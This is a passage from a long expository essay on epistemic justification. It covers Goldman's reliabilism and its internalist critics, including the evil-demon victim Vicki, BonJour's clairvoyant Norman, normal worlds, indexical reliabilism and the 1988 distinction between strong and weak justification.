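4. We believe that it is optimal, and reliable processes caused that belief.
5. Applied to a person's present condition, the rule prescribes the belief that it is itself optimal.
6. It is the proper rule to choose from a neutral inner standpoint.

For an externalist, the right rules are those that are in fact best. To show why internalists reject this condition, Goldman imagined a rule consisting of a very long list of true propositions and an instruction to believe them all. Following it would produce no errors, but nobody could responsibly adopt it without first using some other rule to find out that the propositions were true. He conceded that this rule is strange, since it makes no provision for learning from experience, and turned to induction for a better case. Even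 if one way of predicting the future from the past is in fact the best possible, an internalist will not count it as right unless we have some reason to think so.

That suggests that we must be justified in believing the rule optimal. But this condition is circular, because the right rule was supposed to explain what justification is. Asking instead for "grounds" or for a rule we can "certify" is still circular, though less obviously, because those words mean much the same as "justified".

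Requiring only that people believe the rule is optimal avoids circularity but is too permissive, since they might believe it because it came to them in a dream. Adding that reliable processes must have caused the belief would exclude the dream. This isn't circular, because Goldman had defined reliability without using the idea of justification. But it doesn't satisfy the internalist, who objected to requiring actual optimality because people may be unable to tell which rule is optimal. They may be equally unable to tell what caused their belief that a rule is optimal.

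It is also unclear who "we" are. People disagree about rules, and most have never thought about doxastic decision principles at all. If a rule had to be believed optimal by the person following it, most people would have no right rule, and none of their beliefs would be justified or unjustified. Requiring a rule to be self-prescribing avoids this, because the test is what the rule would prescribe if a person applied it. But rival rules can each prescribe belief in their own optimality. Someone who follows scientific method may conclude that scientific method is best, and someone who follows apparent revelations may receive a revelation in favour of following revelations.

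### Two men with the same evidence

Several of these conditions work better if a rule can be right for one person and wrong for another. Internalists had not usually wanted that, so Goldman looked for a case that might persuade them. Two men from different cultures and periods consider the same scientific hypothesis and have the same observations bearing on it. The first belongs to a community in which nobody has thought of precise experiments or statistics, while the second is trained in both. Each follows the rule he thinks best. The first man's rule prescribes belief in the hypothesis, and the second man's does not. Both may seem justified, since the first man is doing what he thinks best and nobody in his community has invented the techniques that would correct him.

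Goldman thought this plausible but not convincing. A defender of a single standard can reply that we excuse the pre-scientific man because the right rule would be hard for someone in his position to identify, but that his belief is still unjustified. Goldman was inclined to accept this reply, though in 1988 he conceded that such a believer is justified in one sense. On the 1980 view, the same applies to the physician as to the pre-scientific man.

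The case gives relativism less support than it seems to, because a single rule can prescribe different attitudes to people in different conditions. The two men have made the same observations, but their beliefs differ because only one has learned statistics. One rule could prescribe belief to the man without statistics and doubt to the man who knows why the observations are weak evidence. Both would then be justified by the same rule. Whether the optimal rule has that form depends on how often untrained people are right about such hypotheses. If they are usually wrong, it would require the untrained man to suspend judgement.

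Holly Goldman proposed a more difficult case. Someone uses the right rule to investigate which rule is right, and it leads him to believe, falsely, that an inferior rule is the right one. The inferior rule prescribes belief in p, which the right rule forbids. Alvin Goldman held that this person is not justified in believing p. But the person is justified in believing that he is justified in believing p, so Alvin Goldman had to deny that being justified in believing that a belief is justified guarantees that it is. This result is uncomfortable because the person has investigated his methods as well as anyone could and is still unjustified when he relies on what he found.

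### The neutral standpoint

The remaining proposal comes from Descartes. A person sets aside her beliefs about the world, because she has not yet adopted a rule that permits them, and then asks which rule to adopt. Goldman compared this to John Rawls's "original position", an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. For the sake of argument, Goldman let the person keep her beliefs about her own current states of mind.

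Suppose she considers the rule "Whenever you have a certain sequence of sensations, believe that there is a doorknob in front of you." To work out its expected score, she needs to estimate how often such sensations come from doorknobs and how often from hallucinations. Any such estimate is a belief about the world, so she isn't allowed to have one. She can't rely on logic either, since people make mistakes about logic and she isn't yet allowed to trust her reasoning.

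Some ways of making decisions don't use probabilities. Under maximin, a person compares the worst possible outcomes of her options and chooses the best of these. In the scoring example with w = 1, the venturesome rule scores −90 at worst, if all 90 of its beliefs are false, and the cautious rule scores −50 at worst. Never believing anything always scores 0, so maximin selects it. Under maximax, a person compares the best possible outcomes instead. These are 90, 50 and 0, so maximax selects the venturesome rule.

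Under maximax, a still bolder rule that had her answer every question would be better. But there are 2^100 ways of answering 100 yes-or-no questions, and each would score 100 if it were right, so maximax gives no way to choose among them. More importantly, the neutral standpoint gives no reason to prefer either criterion. Maximin suits a pessimist and maximax an optimist, and a person with no beliefs about the world has no reason to be either. An internalist who found an independent argument for maximin would get a definite answer, but it would be that nobody is justified in believing anything.

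Goldman also considered whether internalists might do better with another goal. Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, and it gives nobody a reason to run another experiment. C. S. Peirce thought that inquiry aims at settled opinion, but people could settle their opinions by refusing to change their minds.

### What internalists can do without

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a person without beliefs could select the right rule, but few internalists think so. Goldman conceded that the internalism he described may not fit most historical epistemologists. He did not count Chisholm as a thorough internalist, because Chisholm started from common judgements about which beliefs are justified.

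Internalism does not need a unique rule either. Goldman suggested that when several rules tie for best, a belief is justified if at least one of them prescribes it. Internalists can say the same if they have some way of ruling out enough of the candidate rules, but they have none from the neutral standpoint. The remaining rules would include some that prescribe opposite answers to every question, so any belief would be justified.

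Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, offered an account that requires no choice of rules. On their view, an attitude to a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has then. For example, everyone should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks in existence is even. They pointed out that this principle is a test for attitudes, as act-utilitarianism is for actions, and not an instruction to believe anything. People can fail the test without being at fault. A paranoid man who cannot help believing that someone is spying on him may deserve no blame, but his belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it.

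In "Internalism Defended", Feldman and Conee used five examples to argue for internalism more generally. In one, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and believe that it is very warm today because they have read yesterday's forecast. When Bob goes outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In another, an expert and a novice see the same woodpecker equally well, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. In every example, a mental difference explains the difference in justification. Feldman and Conee admitted that this is not a proof. To refute them, a critic would need two people who are mentally alike but differ in justification.

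Goldman had already described such a pair of cases in 1999. Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she learned it. In one version she read it in the *New York Times*, and in the other in the *National Inquirer*, which Goldman took to be unreliable. He judged her belief justified only in the first. Feldman and Conee answered that it is justified in both, and that the second is a Gettier case, a justified belief that is true by luck. They supposed that she learned about broccoli from the *Inquirer* and about peas from the *Times*, and has forgotten both sources. It would be completely unreasonable, they argued, for her to give up one belief and keep the other. Their argument is persuasive if the question is what Sally should do now. On that question Goldman's 1980 theory supports them, since it excludes her past from the inputs.

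William Alston raised another objection. He argued that if people must have access to their grounds in order to regulate their beliefs, they must also be able to tell which grounds justify which beliefs, and few people can. Feldman and Conee replied that this applies only to those who derive internalism from a duty to regulate one's beliefs, which they did not. Evidence can justify a belief even if the believer has no view about why it does. The birdwatcher has to know what woodpeckers look like, but she needs no theory of justification. This is the best internalist answer to Goldman, because the conditions he rejected were attempts to say how believers might certify a rule, and on Feldman and Conee's view believers don't have to certify one.

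The answer does not explain why a body of evidence fits one attitude and not another. In *Epistemic Norms*, Pollock (1987), himself an internalist, thought this the most telling objection to existing internalist theories. Internalists had collected rules that seemed right without giving a systematic account of why they were right. Pollock also distinguished two kinds of externalism by analogy with act- and rule-utilitarianism. A belief externalist puts external facts such as reliability into the rules themselves, while a norm externalist accepts rules that mention only internal states but selects those rules by external facts.

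Goldman's 1980 proposal, norm externalism, is closer to Feldman and Conee's view than one would expect from the labels. Within a single world, the optimal rule has the same result for any two people whose minds are alike. The views differ across worlds, because a rule that works well in one world may work badly in another.

In 2009, Goldman based a new argument against internalism on the correctness of the rules. He argued that the rule connecting a person's evidence with a justified belief must be correct independently of anyone's mind, so something external always helps to make the belief justified. Barceló Aspeitia (2011), in *An Insubstantial Externalism*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that a compact disc is not round in itself. The disc is round because every point on its edge is equally far from its centre. The geometrical truth connecting those two facts does not depend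 on the disc, but the disc is still round in itself. The reply seems right about what makes a property internal, but it leaves open what makes the rules correct, which was Goldman's question in 1980.

It also leaves the undecided believer without advice, and some internalists are unwilling to give up that guidance. *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification* defends the older view that if justification is a matter of duties meant to guide belief, people must have access to whatever justifies their beliefs. Internalists who accept this view must respond to Alston.

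### Starting from habit

Externalists must also say what people should do while they look for the optimal rule, if it is hard to find. Goldman replied that internalists face the same question about their own right rule, and that people can start forming beliefs without a rule. Perception produces beliefs automatically, and human beings, like other animals, expect the future to resemble the past. Some beliefs must come from native habits like these, because if every choice of a rule rested on beliefs formed under an earlier chosen rule, the series of choices could never have started.

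Goldman sketched how a creature might go on from there. It predicts an event, sees that the event has not happened, remembers the prediction, and concludes that whatever produced the prediction is not entirely reliable. After enough such cases, it can tell better ways of forming beliefs from worse ones and propose rules to correct its biases. A nearly optimal rule can still help, because it will prescribe mostly the same beliefs as the optimal one. Even if the creature can't choose its beliefs directly, it may be able to choose where to look and which hypotheses to consider.

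Pollock agreed that people cannot begin by consulting rules, since they would need further rules to apply the first ones. He compared reasoning to riding a bicycle, which people do by following norms they no longer think about. But a rider responds to sensations of balance, not to the bicycle's tilt, and Pollock concluded from this that nobody can follow a norm that refers directly to reliability. Goldman could agree, because he had never claimed that believers use reliability as an input when they follow a rule.

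Some native habits are bad. Pollock described a friend who drove off before it began to snow. When he wondered whether she had taken a coat, he caught himself thinking that she must have, then realised he had no reason to believe it. Wishful thinking comes as naturally as seeing, and someone who checks her beliefs afterwards may think wishfully about the results. So Goldman's account explains how inquiry can start without a rule, but not why it should improve. That depends on whether people notice their failures and how they interpret them. The physician, for example, sees most of her patients stay ill after taking the powder, but she has learned from her textbook to conclude that they took it too late.

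## Deceived believers, clairvoyants and the turn to rules (1980 to 1986)

The physician and the horse buyer are imperfect test cases because people can argue about which books the physician had access to and what the buyer noticed about the horses. In the early 1980s, critics of reliabilism devised two cases that leave less room for such arguments. One involves a person who reasons as well as anyone could and is nearly always wrong, and the other a man who is always right but has no reason to trust himself. Goldman tried to answer both in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), but within two years he had given up part of his answer.

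### The demon's victim

Descartes imagined a deceiving demon to ask whether he knew anything about the world. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, used the demon to object to reliabilism. They imagined that a demon or a malevolent scientist had secretly made our perception, memory and inference unreliable. Reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable, because our experiences and reasoning would be exactly what they would be if nothing were wrong. Cohen, who had discovered the problem as a graduate student, developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984).

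Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* gives a modern version of the deceived-believer case used to object to reliabilism. A woman walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her mental double in another possible world, floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Vicki wrongly believes that there are trees and paths in front of her.

1. Vicki's beliefs are as justified as those of the woman in the park, whose beliefs are justified.
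2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are unreliable.
3. Therefore, a belief can be justified even if no reliable process produced it.

The argument is valid, so a reliabilist has to reject one of the first two steps. They could reject the second by measuring the reliability of Vicki's processes somewhere other than in her vat. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded from such cases that reliability has nothing to do with justification. That goes too far, since justification might still require Vicki's processes to be reliable in some other setting.

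Vicki is a clearer case than the physician because no investigation open to her would expose the computer, whereas a trial would have exposed the powder. She is therefore using the best standards available to her in any sense of "available".

Why accept the first step? Lehrer and Cohen argued that justification is a normative concept, which evaluates how well people have pursued the goals of having true beliefs and avoiding error. An improbable piece of bad luck does not make Vicki's pursuit any worse. Cohen added in 1984 that people whose beliefs suit their evidence are not responsible for circumstances they cannot know about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* points out a gap in this reasoning. Permissibility is a normative concept too, yet people sometimes do impermissible things because of facts they had no way of knowing, and we excuse them. (Whether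 Vicki is merely excused later became a dispute of its own.)

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham calls this the "heroic" response, borrowing the word from Ernest Sosa. These reliabilists usually grant that she is rational, and they suspect that their opponents have confused rationality with justification. Jack Lyons points out that her inferences are still conditionally reliable. If she infers that there is a tree ahead from her belief that there is an oak ahead, her inference is as good as anyone's, though it starts from a false belief. This gives her some credit for her inferences, but none for the perceptual beliefs that people find hardest to condemn.

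Lehrer and Cohen's own theory still gave reliability a role. On their view, a belief is justified for a person when it is more probable than any competing claim, given everything she accepts in the interest of truth. The competitors include the claim that her eyes are unreliable in the present conditions. So she must accept things that make her own reliability probable, but she need not be right about it. Vicki meets this condition, and Lehrer called her status personal justification. He and Cohen also felt that she is not quite as well justified as she thinks. She lacks what they called verific justification, which requires a belief to remain justified after all errors are removed from what the person accepts.

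They admitted that, on their theory, someone who sees a table but has no idea whether her eyes are reliable has information about the table but neither justification nor knowledge. Goldman had already objected to conditions of this kind in 1979, because young children and animals have no views about their own belief-forming processes.

### Norman

In a case Laurence BonJour published in 1980, a man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. He has no evidence either way about whether such a power is possible or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, which is true. He has no image of the President or the city, only the belief.

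1. A perfectly reliable process produced Norman's belief.
2. Norman's belief is not justified.
3. Therefore, a reliable process is not enough to make a belief justified.

Norman has less to go on than the horse buyer, who at least looked at the horse. Whether this difference matters depends on what justification requires besides reliability. In *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Alston thought that it requires a ground that the believer is aware of or could easily become aware of. He described a man named Sam who keeps finding himself with firm beliefs about the weather in distant places, such as that it is 66 degrees and raining in Bombay. Sam is almost always right, but he cannot say what led him to these beliefs. Ordinary perceivers can at least say that they went by how the thing looked. The horse buyer could say the same, so he might meet Alston's condition, provided that a horse's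 look is a reliable sign that it will go lame.

Alston thought that Sam knows that it is raining in Bombay, and that the contrast between justified and unjustified beliefs does not apply to beliefs like Sam's, which have no conscious basis. This separates knowledge from justification, which Goldman was unwilling to do. It also weakens Norman's case as an objection to reliabilist theories of knowledge, though not to reliabilist theories of justification.

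According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but is defeated. It is hard to say what defeats it, since BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against his power. One could reply that this stipulation is hard to take seriously, because an adult knows that people don't normally learn a stranger's whereabouts by having a conviction about them, and that is a reason for doubt. Rabinowitz (2005), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, defends Goldman similarly, arguing that if Norman had reasoned properly, his reasoning would have conflicted with his clairvoyance, and that reasoning should win such conflicts. If Norman really lacked this background knowledge, as a small child might, the defence would fail.

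Lyons changed the theory instead. He holds that a non-inferential belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as sight does, and whose workings the believer cannot introspect. He thinks readers picture Norman as having acquired his power recently, perhaps from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. That seems a fair description of how people read the story. His view commits him to a different verdict on a Norman who was born with the power and grew up using it, and many people would probably accept that verdict.

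### Permission by a right system of rules

Goldman recast his theory in *Epistemology and Cognition* as a theory about rules. His basic principle was that a person's belief in p at a time is justified if and only if a right system of justificational rules permits her to believe p at that time. He added the condition that nothing undermines this permission. For example, she loses it if she believes that she is not permitted to believe p, or if the rules permit her to believe this.

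The principle is deliberately uninformative, so philosophers who disagree about what makes a system of rules right can all accept it. It resembles the 1980 framework, but the rules in that framework were meant to guide believers, so their inputs could only be conditions that believers could recognise in themselves. The 1986 rules permit psychological processes, most of which believers know nothing about.

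Goldman made the rules apply to processes because a rule that permitted people to believe whatever their premises entail would permit too much. Suppose Claude justifiedly believes some premises that entail a conclusion, but comes to believe the conclusion on a hunch, without seeing the connection. That rule would permit his belief, but a rule that permits only certain ways of getting from premises to conclusions need not. Alston complained that Goldman never described an acceptable way of getting from premises to conclusions. Alston thought it was enough to specify which beliefs a mechanism produces from which inputs, without asking what happens in between.

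Rabinowitz sets out three accounts of what makes a system of rules right, all of which Goldman rejected. The first is that the rules follow from logic and probability theory, but logic describes relations between propositions and has no implications about which psychological steps a person may take. The second is that following the rules guarantees a coherent set of beliefs, but a deluded person's fantasies might also be coherent. The third is that the rules match belief to the strength of the evidence. Goldman objected that someone can have excellent evidence without grasping how it supports the belief. Rabinowitz illustrates this with a student who copies the formula for the area of a circle from a friend's notes and can recite the proof, but would just as readily have copied down that electrons have a positive charge.

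Goldman also considered the proposal that a system is right if a community accepts it. The community might be the speakers of a language, the members of a scientific discipline or the believer's peers, and Rabinowitz traces these versions to Wittgenstein, Thomas Kuhn and Richard Rorty. The physician counts as justified on any of these versions, since her colleagues all trusted the textbook. Goldman saw no reason to give a community's approval this authority, given how often past communities have been wrong. Rabinowitz adds that Einstein was justified in believing that measurements of space and time depend on the observer even while his contemporaries thought he was wrong.

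This argument defeats the appeal to community, but not the view that justification comes from following the best available standards. A community may accept standards that are worse than others its members could identify. Einstein may well have been using the best standards available in 1905, whatever his colleagues thought of the results.

### The truth-linked criterion

Goldman's own criterion was truth-linked. A system of rules is right if and only if it permits certain basic psychological processes, and the proportion of true beliefs among all the beliefs that would result from using them meets a specified high threshold, greater than one half.

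He chose the proportion of beliefs that are true, rather than the number of true beliefs, because the number is too easy to raise. Someone who believed every proposition and its negation would believe every truth, but half of her beliefs would be false.

Applying the criterion to whole systems creates a loophole. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system permits two processes: vision, which gives 9,700 true beliefs out of 10,000, and guessing, which gives 30 out of 100. The system is right 9,730 times out of 10,100, or about 96% of the time, so it passes and the guesses count as justified. Alston thought Goldman had in mind a minimum that each process must meet, which closes the loophole.

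Alston, however, objected to requiring the same minimum reliability of every process. Working out a colleague's motives from his behaviour and remembering early childhood are both much less reliable than seeing what is in front of us. We would not accept eyesight that was no more reliable than our memory of early childhood, yet some beliefs about motives and childhood are surely justified. Alston therefore wanted to set the standard for each process partly by how reliable experience has taught us to expect it to be, with an absolute minimum below which no process could justify a belief.

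Goldman had considered making the threshold relative to human resources. In one version, a system is right if the processes it permits yield the highest proportion of truths that humanly available processes can achieve. This comes close to defining justification by the best available standards, with the whole species in place of the individual. Goldman tentatively preferred a fixed threshold. If humans could be right at most four times in ten on some subject, his criterion would leave everyone's beliefs about it unjustified. Alston's compromise doesn't help the physician either, because two cures in ten would fall below any sensible minimum.

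The criterion applied only to the processes that people are born with. Goldman had a separate test for learned methods, such as the physician's use of her textbook. The method had to be reliable, and the person had to have acquired it in a suitable way.

Roderick Firth raised a more general objection to truth-linked criteria. He argued that to discover which rules lead to truth, people must first identify some true beliefs, and to do that they must already rely on some rules. According to Rabinowitz, Goldman replied that this problem is not specific to truth-linked criteria, because anyone who tries to find out whether a system is coherent, or whether a community accepts it, also has to use the processes under examination. He added that a criterion can be correct even when it is hard to apply. This reply is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who wants standards that people can identify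 as good.

### Normal worlds

The criterion does not yet settle Vicki's case, because it doesn't specify in which worlds to measure the proportion of true beliefs. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring it in "normal worlds", which are worlds where the general beliefs people share about the kinds of objects, events and changes that occur in the actual world are true. A system of rules is right, whatever world it is used in, if and only if it produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs in normal worlds.

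On this approach, a right system permits Vicki's beliefs despite the computer. She takes her experiences at face value, and people who do this are mostly right in a world that fits our general beliefs. The system doesn't permit Norman's beliefs, because we don't believe that the world contains clairvoyance. The approach also developed Goldman's 1979 suggestion that we condemn wishful thinking because we believe it is unreliable, whether or not it is.

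Two years later he abandoned it. He no longer knew which general beliefs were supposed to count, and whichever he chose, very different worlds would fit them. It was also unclear who "we" were. He accepted a counterexample, which he credited to Cohen. In some distant world there are clairvoyance waves, much like light and sound, and the inhabitants use them to detect their surroundings accurately. Surely their beliefs can be justified. But clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, so the theory implies that they can't be justified.

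The three cases together show why the theory was attractive and why it failed.

| Believer | Process reliable in the believer's own world? | Process reliable in normal worlds? | Common verdict on the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicki | No | Yes | Justified |
| Norman | Yes | No | Not justified |
| People who sense clairvoyance waves | Yes | No | Justified |

Judging reliability in normal worlds gives the common verdict on Vicki and Norman, while judging it in the believer's own world gives the common verdict only on the people who sense the waves. No test based only on these two columns can give all three verdicts, because Norman and the people who sense the waves have the same entries in both. Keeping all three verdicts requires another difference between Norman and these people, such as a defeater or Lyons's condition on how the power developed.

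Alston gave a similar counterexample, in which people have an innate tendency to form beliefs from spontaneous fantasy, and an indulgent deity ensures that these beliefs are generally true. Fantasy would mislead people in worlds like ours, but Alston called it chauvinism to deny on that basis that the inhabitants' beliefs are justified. His example is less convincing than the one about waves, because the waves carry information to the people who sense them, whereas in Alston's world, as in Goldman's world of granted wishes, the facts are arranged to suit the beliefs.

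Pollock and Cruz added that the theory puts no limits on how we came by our general beliefs. If we had firmly believed in witchcraft, normal worlds would have contained witches, and processes reliable only where there are witches would have justified beliefs. Graham noticed that our general beliefs probably contain hidden contradictions. If so, they cannot all be true, and there are no normal worlds.

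Alston agreed with Goldman that a process's actual record is the wrong measure. A process nobody has ever used could still be reliable, and a bad process used only once might happen to give a true belief. He proposed asking how a process would perform in the sort of circumstances people typically encounter. Goldman's replacement in 1988 was similar, using worlds close to the believer's own. Vicki's perception is unreliable again on that measure, and Goldman counted her as only weakly justified.

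### Can rules permit a belief?

Alston also criticised the idea that rules permit beliefs. Rules of permission make sense for things that people can choose to do, such as closing a door. When it seems obvious to someone that it is raining, she believes it and cannot choose otherwise. Goldman's defenders could answer that people influence their beliefs in the long run by deciding what to read or whom to ask. Alston replied that this would support rules about reading and asking, but not about beliefs. People can also influence their blood pressure in the long run, but it would be ridiculous to forbid someone to have a certain blood pressure at noon.

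His remedy was to replace permission with evaluation, so that a belief is justified if and only if a right system of principles would evaluate it positively. The rest of Goldman's theory could stay, and Alston described the disagreement as a family squabble. The change does matter for the physician, who did her best. Saying that she was not permitted to hold her belief sounds like an unfair accusation, but it is easier to accept that the belief rates poorly.

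### Fixing reliability by the actual world

Other reliabilists tried to defend the justification of Vicki's beliefs by appealing to the facts about our world rather than to what we believe about it. Goldman had considered this in 1979 and returned to it in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism*, where he suggested fixing the link between experience and truth by the correlations that hold in the actual world. Visual experiences of trees usually go with trees in our world, so they support beliefs about trees in every world, including in Vicki's vat. Goldman thought this might appeal to some evidentialists, since it keeps the relation between evidence and belief the same in every possible world, but he doubted that Feldman and Conee would welcome it.

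People who sense clairvoyance waves are as much a problem for this view as for the normal-worlds view. Their process is not reliable in our world, which has no such waves. As Graham argues, there could be good ways of forming beliefs that do not exist in our world and would not work here if they did.

Juan Comesaña tries to do better with indexical reliabilism, which builds on work by Sosa. An indexical is a word such as "here", whose reference depends on where the speaker is. Comesaña holds that "Vicki's belief is justified" has two readings. It can mean that her process is reliable in the speaker's world, which is true when we say it, or that her process is reliable in the world where she holds the belief, which is false. People who find her justified have the first reading in mind, and the second explains why a reliabilist might disagree.

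When the people who sense the waves call their own beliefs justified, they are right on both readings. But when we call those beliefs justified, we are wrong on the reading on which Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham finds it implausible that they would be right to call their beliefs justified and we would be wrong to agree. We could switch to the other reading for them, but then we would be choosing the reading to get the verdict we already wanted, and the theory would not explain it.

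It is also doubtful that the sentence has both readings. Comesaña relied on Robert Stalnaker's framework for describing how a sentence's content depends on the world in which someone uses it. Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon* that the framework does not yield the two readings he needs. In *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (2024), Ask Zaar concludes that the theory is untenable until someone explains the linguistic mechanism behind "actually reliable". Without such a mechanism, the theory collapses into the claim that there are two concepts of justification. Goldman had made a related complaint about Sosa's version in 1993, since he did not think ordinary people evaluate beliefs relative to different sets of circumstances in this way.

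Faria (2017), in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo gênio maligno*, prefers to measure reliability in the normal conditions for using a process. Graham's own account does too. He explains what is normal for perception by its function, using theories that derive a thing's function from its history, so what is normal no longer depends on our general beliefs. Vicki's perception then counts as reliable because its normal conditions do not include vats, and the wave-sensers' clairvoyance can count too if it developed to detect what the waves carry. A double of Vicki whose brain came together by chance a moment ago is a harder case. Her perception has no history, so it has no function on these theories, but her beliefs seem no less reasonable than Vicki's.

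## Strong and weak justification (1988)

Once Goldman had given up normal worlds, he needed another explanation of why Vicki's beliefs seem justified even though her perception misleads her. In "Strong and Weak Justification" he proposed that people evaluate beliefs in two ways and use the word "justified" for both. A strongly justified belief is well formed, which for Goldman means mainly that reliable processes and methods produced it. A weakly justified belief is badly formed, but the believer is not to blame. Other philosophers had already distinguished kinds of justification, as Lehrer and Cohen did with personal and verific justification. Goldman thought strong and weak justification were both legitimate.

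### The zodiac and the battle

Goldman imagined an ancient or medieval culture with very unreliable ways of forming beliefs about the future and the unobserved. Its members consult oracles and the stars, and they accept the doctrine of signatures, according to which a plant's appearance shows what it cures. None of them has thought of probability, statistics or experiments. One member forms a belief about the outcome of a coming battle by reading the zodiac in the approved way. The question is whether his belief is justified.

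Mattey explains why people are drawn to both answers. Even if the battle went as the man predicted, hardly anyone would say that he knew it would. Since the case involves no coincidence like Smith's, the natural explanation is that his belief was not justified. But everyone around him approves of the method, and he has no training to help him find its flaws. It seems wrong to blame him, which makes it tempting to call his belief justified.

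In 1980 Goldman was inclined to call a similar pre-scientific man excused but unjustified. By 1988 he thought that no single conception could account for everything people are inclined to say about such cases. He still denied that the astrology believer had the justification that knowledge requires, but he was now willing to call the man's blamelessness a kind of justification too. That let him say something favourable about Vicki without having to find a world in which her perception works.

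An obvious objection is that the believer could have counted the predictions that came true. Goldman answered that the community's astrologers blame every failure on someone's misuse of the method. *Rule Reliabilism and The Evil-Demon Problem*, a textbook chapter, quotes his remark that these experts have ways to protect their theory "from easy falsification". Exposing them would take sophisticated methods that the culture lacks.

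Some invented figures show how well this can work. Suppose the man counts 100 predictions, and 50 come true. The experts look into the 50 failures and report that in 45 the astrologer used the wrong birth hour for the king or misjudged the position of Mars. If the man sets those aside, he has 50 successes in 55 proper readings, or about 91%. To see the problem, he would have to notice that the experts look for mistakes only after a failure, and that they might have found just as many behind the successes. Noticing this would bring him close to the idea of a controlled test. Without the experts, the case would be much weaker, since a man who can count has a fair chance of noticing that a method fails half the time.

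### Strong justification

Goldman kept his 1986 distinction between processes, which are built in, such as seeing, and methods, which people learn and apply, such as a statistical test or a horoscope. He stated his conditions separately for each.

A belief formed by a method is strongly justified at the level of methods when it meets three conditions:

- The method is reliable.
- The person acquired the method by means that are themselves reliable, or that tend to produce reliable methods.
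- Nothing in the person's state of mind undermines the method. For example, she neither believes nor has justification for believing that it is unreliable.

For processes, Goldman's simplified statement requires only that the process be reliable and that nothing undermine it. It has no requirement about how the process was acquired, since that would make little sense for a process someone was born with. A belief formed with the help of a method is fully justified only if it meets the requirements for both processes and methods.

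The astrology believer fails at the level of methods. He can still do well at the level of processes, since his eyesight and his memory for the positions of the planets may be excellent. The same is true of the eighteenth-century physician. Vicki fails at the more basic level of processes, because her perception is unreliable.

The horse buyer doesn't fit the scheme well. His way of judging horses isn't built in, because he learned it, and it isn't a procedure he applies, because he can't state it. Goldman could perhaps say that the buyer uses a built-in capacity for recognising patterns, which years of looking at horses have refined. Many skilled judgements would need a similar explanation.

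The condition about acquiring a method helped Goldman answer Chisholm's objection that reliability was too easy to achieve. Suppose someone reads tea leaves at 2:17 on a particular Friday afternoon to find out the number of planets, and happens to get it right. Nobody can use that method again, so its record will always be perfect. Goldman replied that to use a method a person must represent it in her head, and nobody who reads tea leaves represents the exact time as part of the method. Her method is just reading tea leaves, which has a terrible record. Even if someone did include the time, she could not have acquired such a method in a suitable way. Goldman conceded that if she somehow had, her belief would be strongly justified.

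This reply partly solves the generality problem for methods, because the relevant description of a method is the one the believer has in mind. But it has the odd consequence that two physicians who read the same page and prescribe the same powder can be using methods that differ in reliability. One may think of her method as looking up fevers in this book, and the other may think of hers as looking up whatever is wrong with the patient. If the book is good on broken bones, the second method is more reliable than the first.

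Strong justification also comes in degrees. Goldman compared a person who adds a column of numbers once, from top to bottom, with one who then adds it again in another way and believes the answer only if the two results match. Suppose each way of adding gives the right sum 95 times in 100, the errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. Out of 10,000 sums, the second person will get matching right answers 9,025 times and matching wrong answers two or three times, so about 99.97% of her beliefs will be true. She will have no belief about the remaining sums, which number more than 900. Adding the column once would not meet a stricter requirement that Goldman mentioned but did not pursue, that no other method be more reliable than the one the person used.

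### The four conditions for weak justification

Anyone whose belief is strongly justified is presumably also blameless. But Goldman wanted the two conceptions to contrast, so he restricted weak justification to badly formed beliefs. As Sosa points out in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, it follows that no strongly justified belief is weakly justified. The names are misleading because they suggest that strong justification includes weak justification.

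Rabinowitz sets out the four conditions, which for a belief formed by a method are as follows:

1. The method is unreliable.
2. The believer does not believe that it is unreliable.
3. The believer neither possesses nor has available a reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. There is no process or method that the believer thinks reliable and that would, if used, lead the believer to think the method unreliable.

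The conditions for a process are the same, with "process" in place of "method" where the conditions describe what produced the belief.

The fourth condition differs from the third because it concerns what the believer trusts, whether or not that trust is deserved. Suppose the astrology believer also trusts an oracle, which would have told him, if he had asked, that the zodiac is worthless. The oracle is no more reliable than the zodiac, so it doesn't give him a reliable way of telling that his method is unreliable, and he still meets the third condition. But he fails the fourth, because a source he trusts would have told him to reject his method.

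Goldman applied the conditions to his astrology believer and to the victim of a deceiving demon. Vicki can serve as the victim, with her computer in place of the demon.

| Condition | Astrology believer | Vicki |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unreliable | Zodiac signs do not predict battles | Her perceptual beliefs are nearly all false |
| 2. Not believed to be unreliable | His culture taught him to trust the zodiac | She trusts her eyes, as most people do |
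| 3. No reliable way of telling | The experts explain away the failures he might count | Every check she can make relies on experiences from the computer |
| 4. No trusted way of checking would lead to doubt | The authorities he trusts support the method | Looking again or touching the tree would confirm what she saw |

Both therefore have weakly justified beliefs, and neither has strongly justified ones.

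The usual verdict in the first entry for Vicki also depends on how we describe the process that forms her beliefs. Mattey notes that the process must fail in enough cases to be unreliable, so either the victim is the only one who uses it or the deception is widespread. If Vicki lies in a vat in a world where billions of other people see well, perception may be reliable in that world. Her beliefs would then be strongly justified, unless we describe the process as "perception by someone in a vat".

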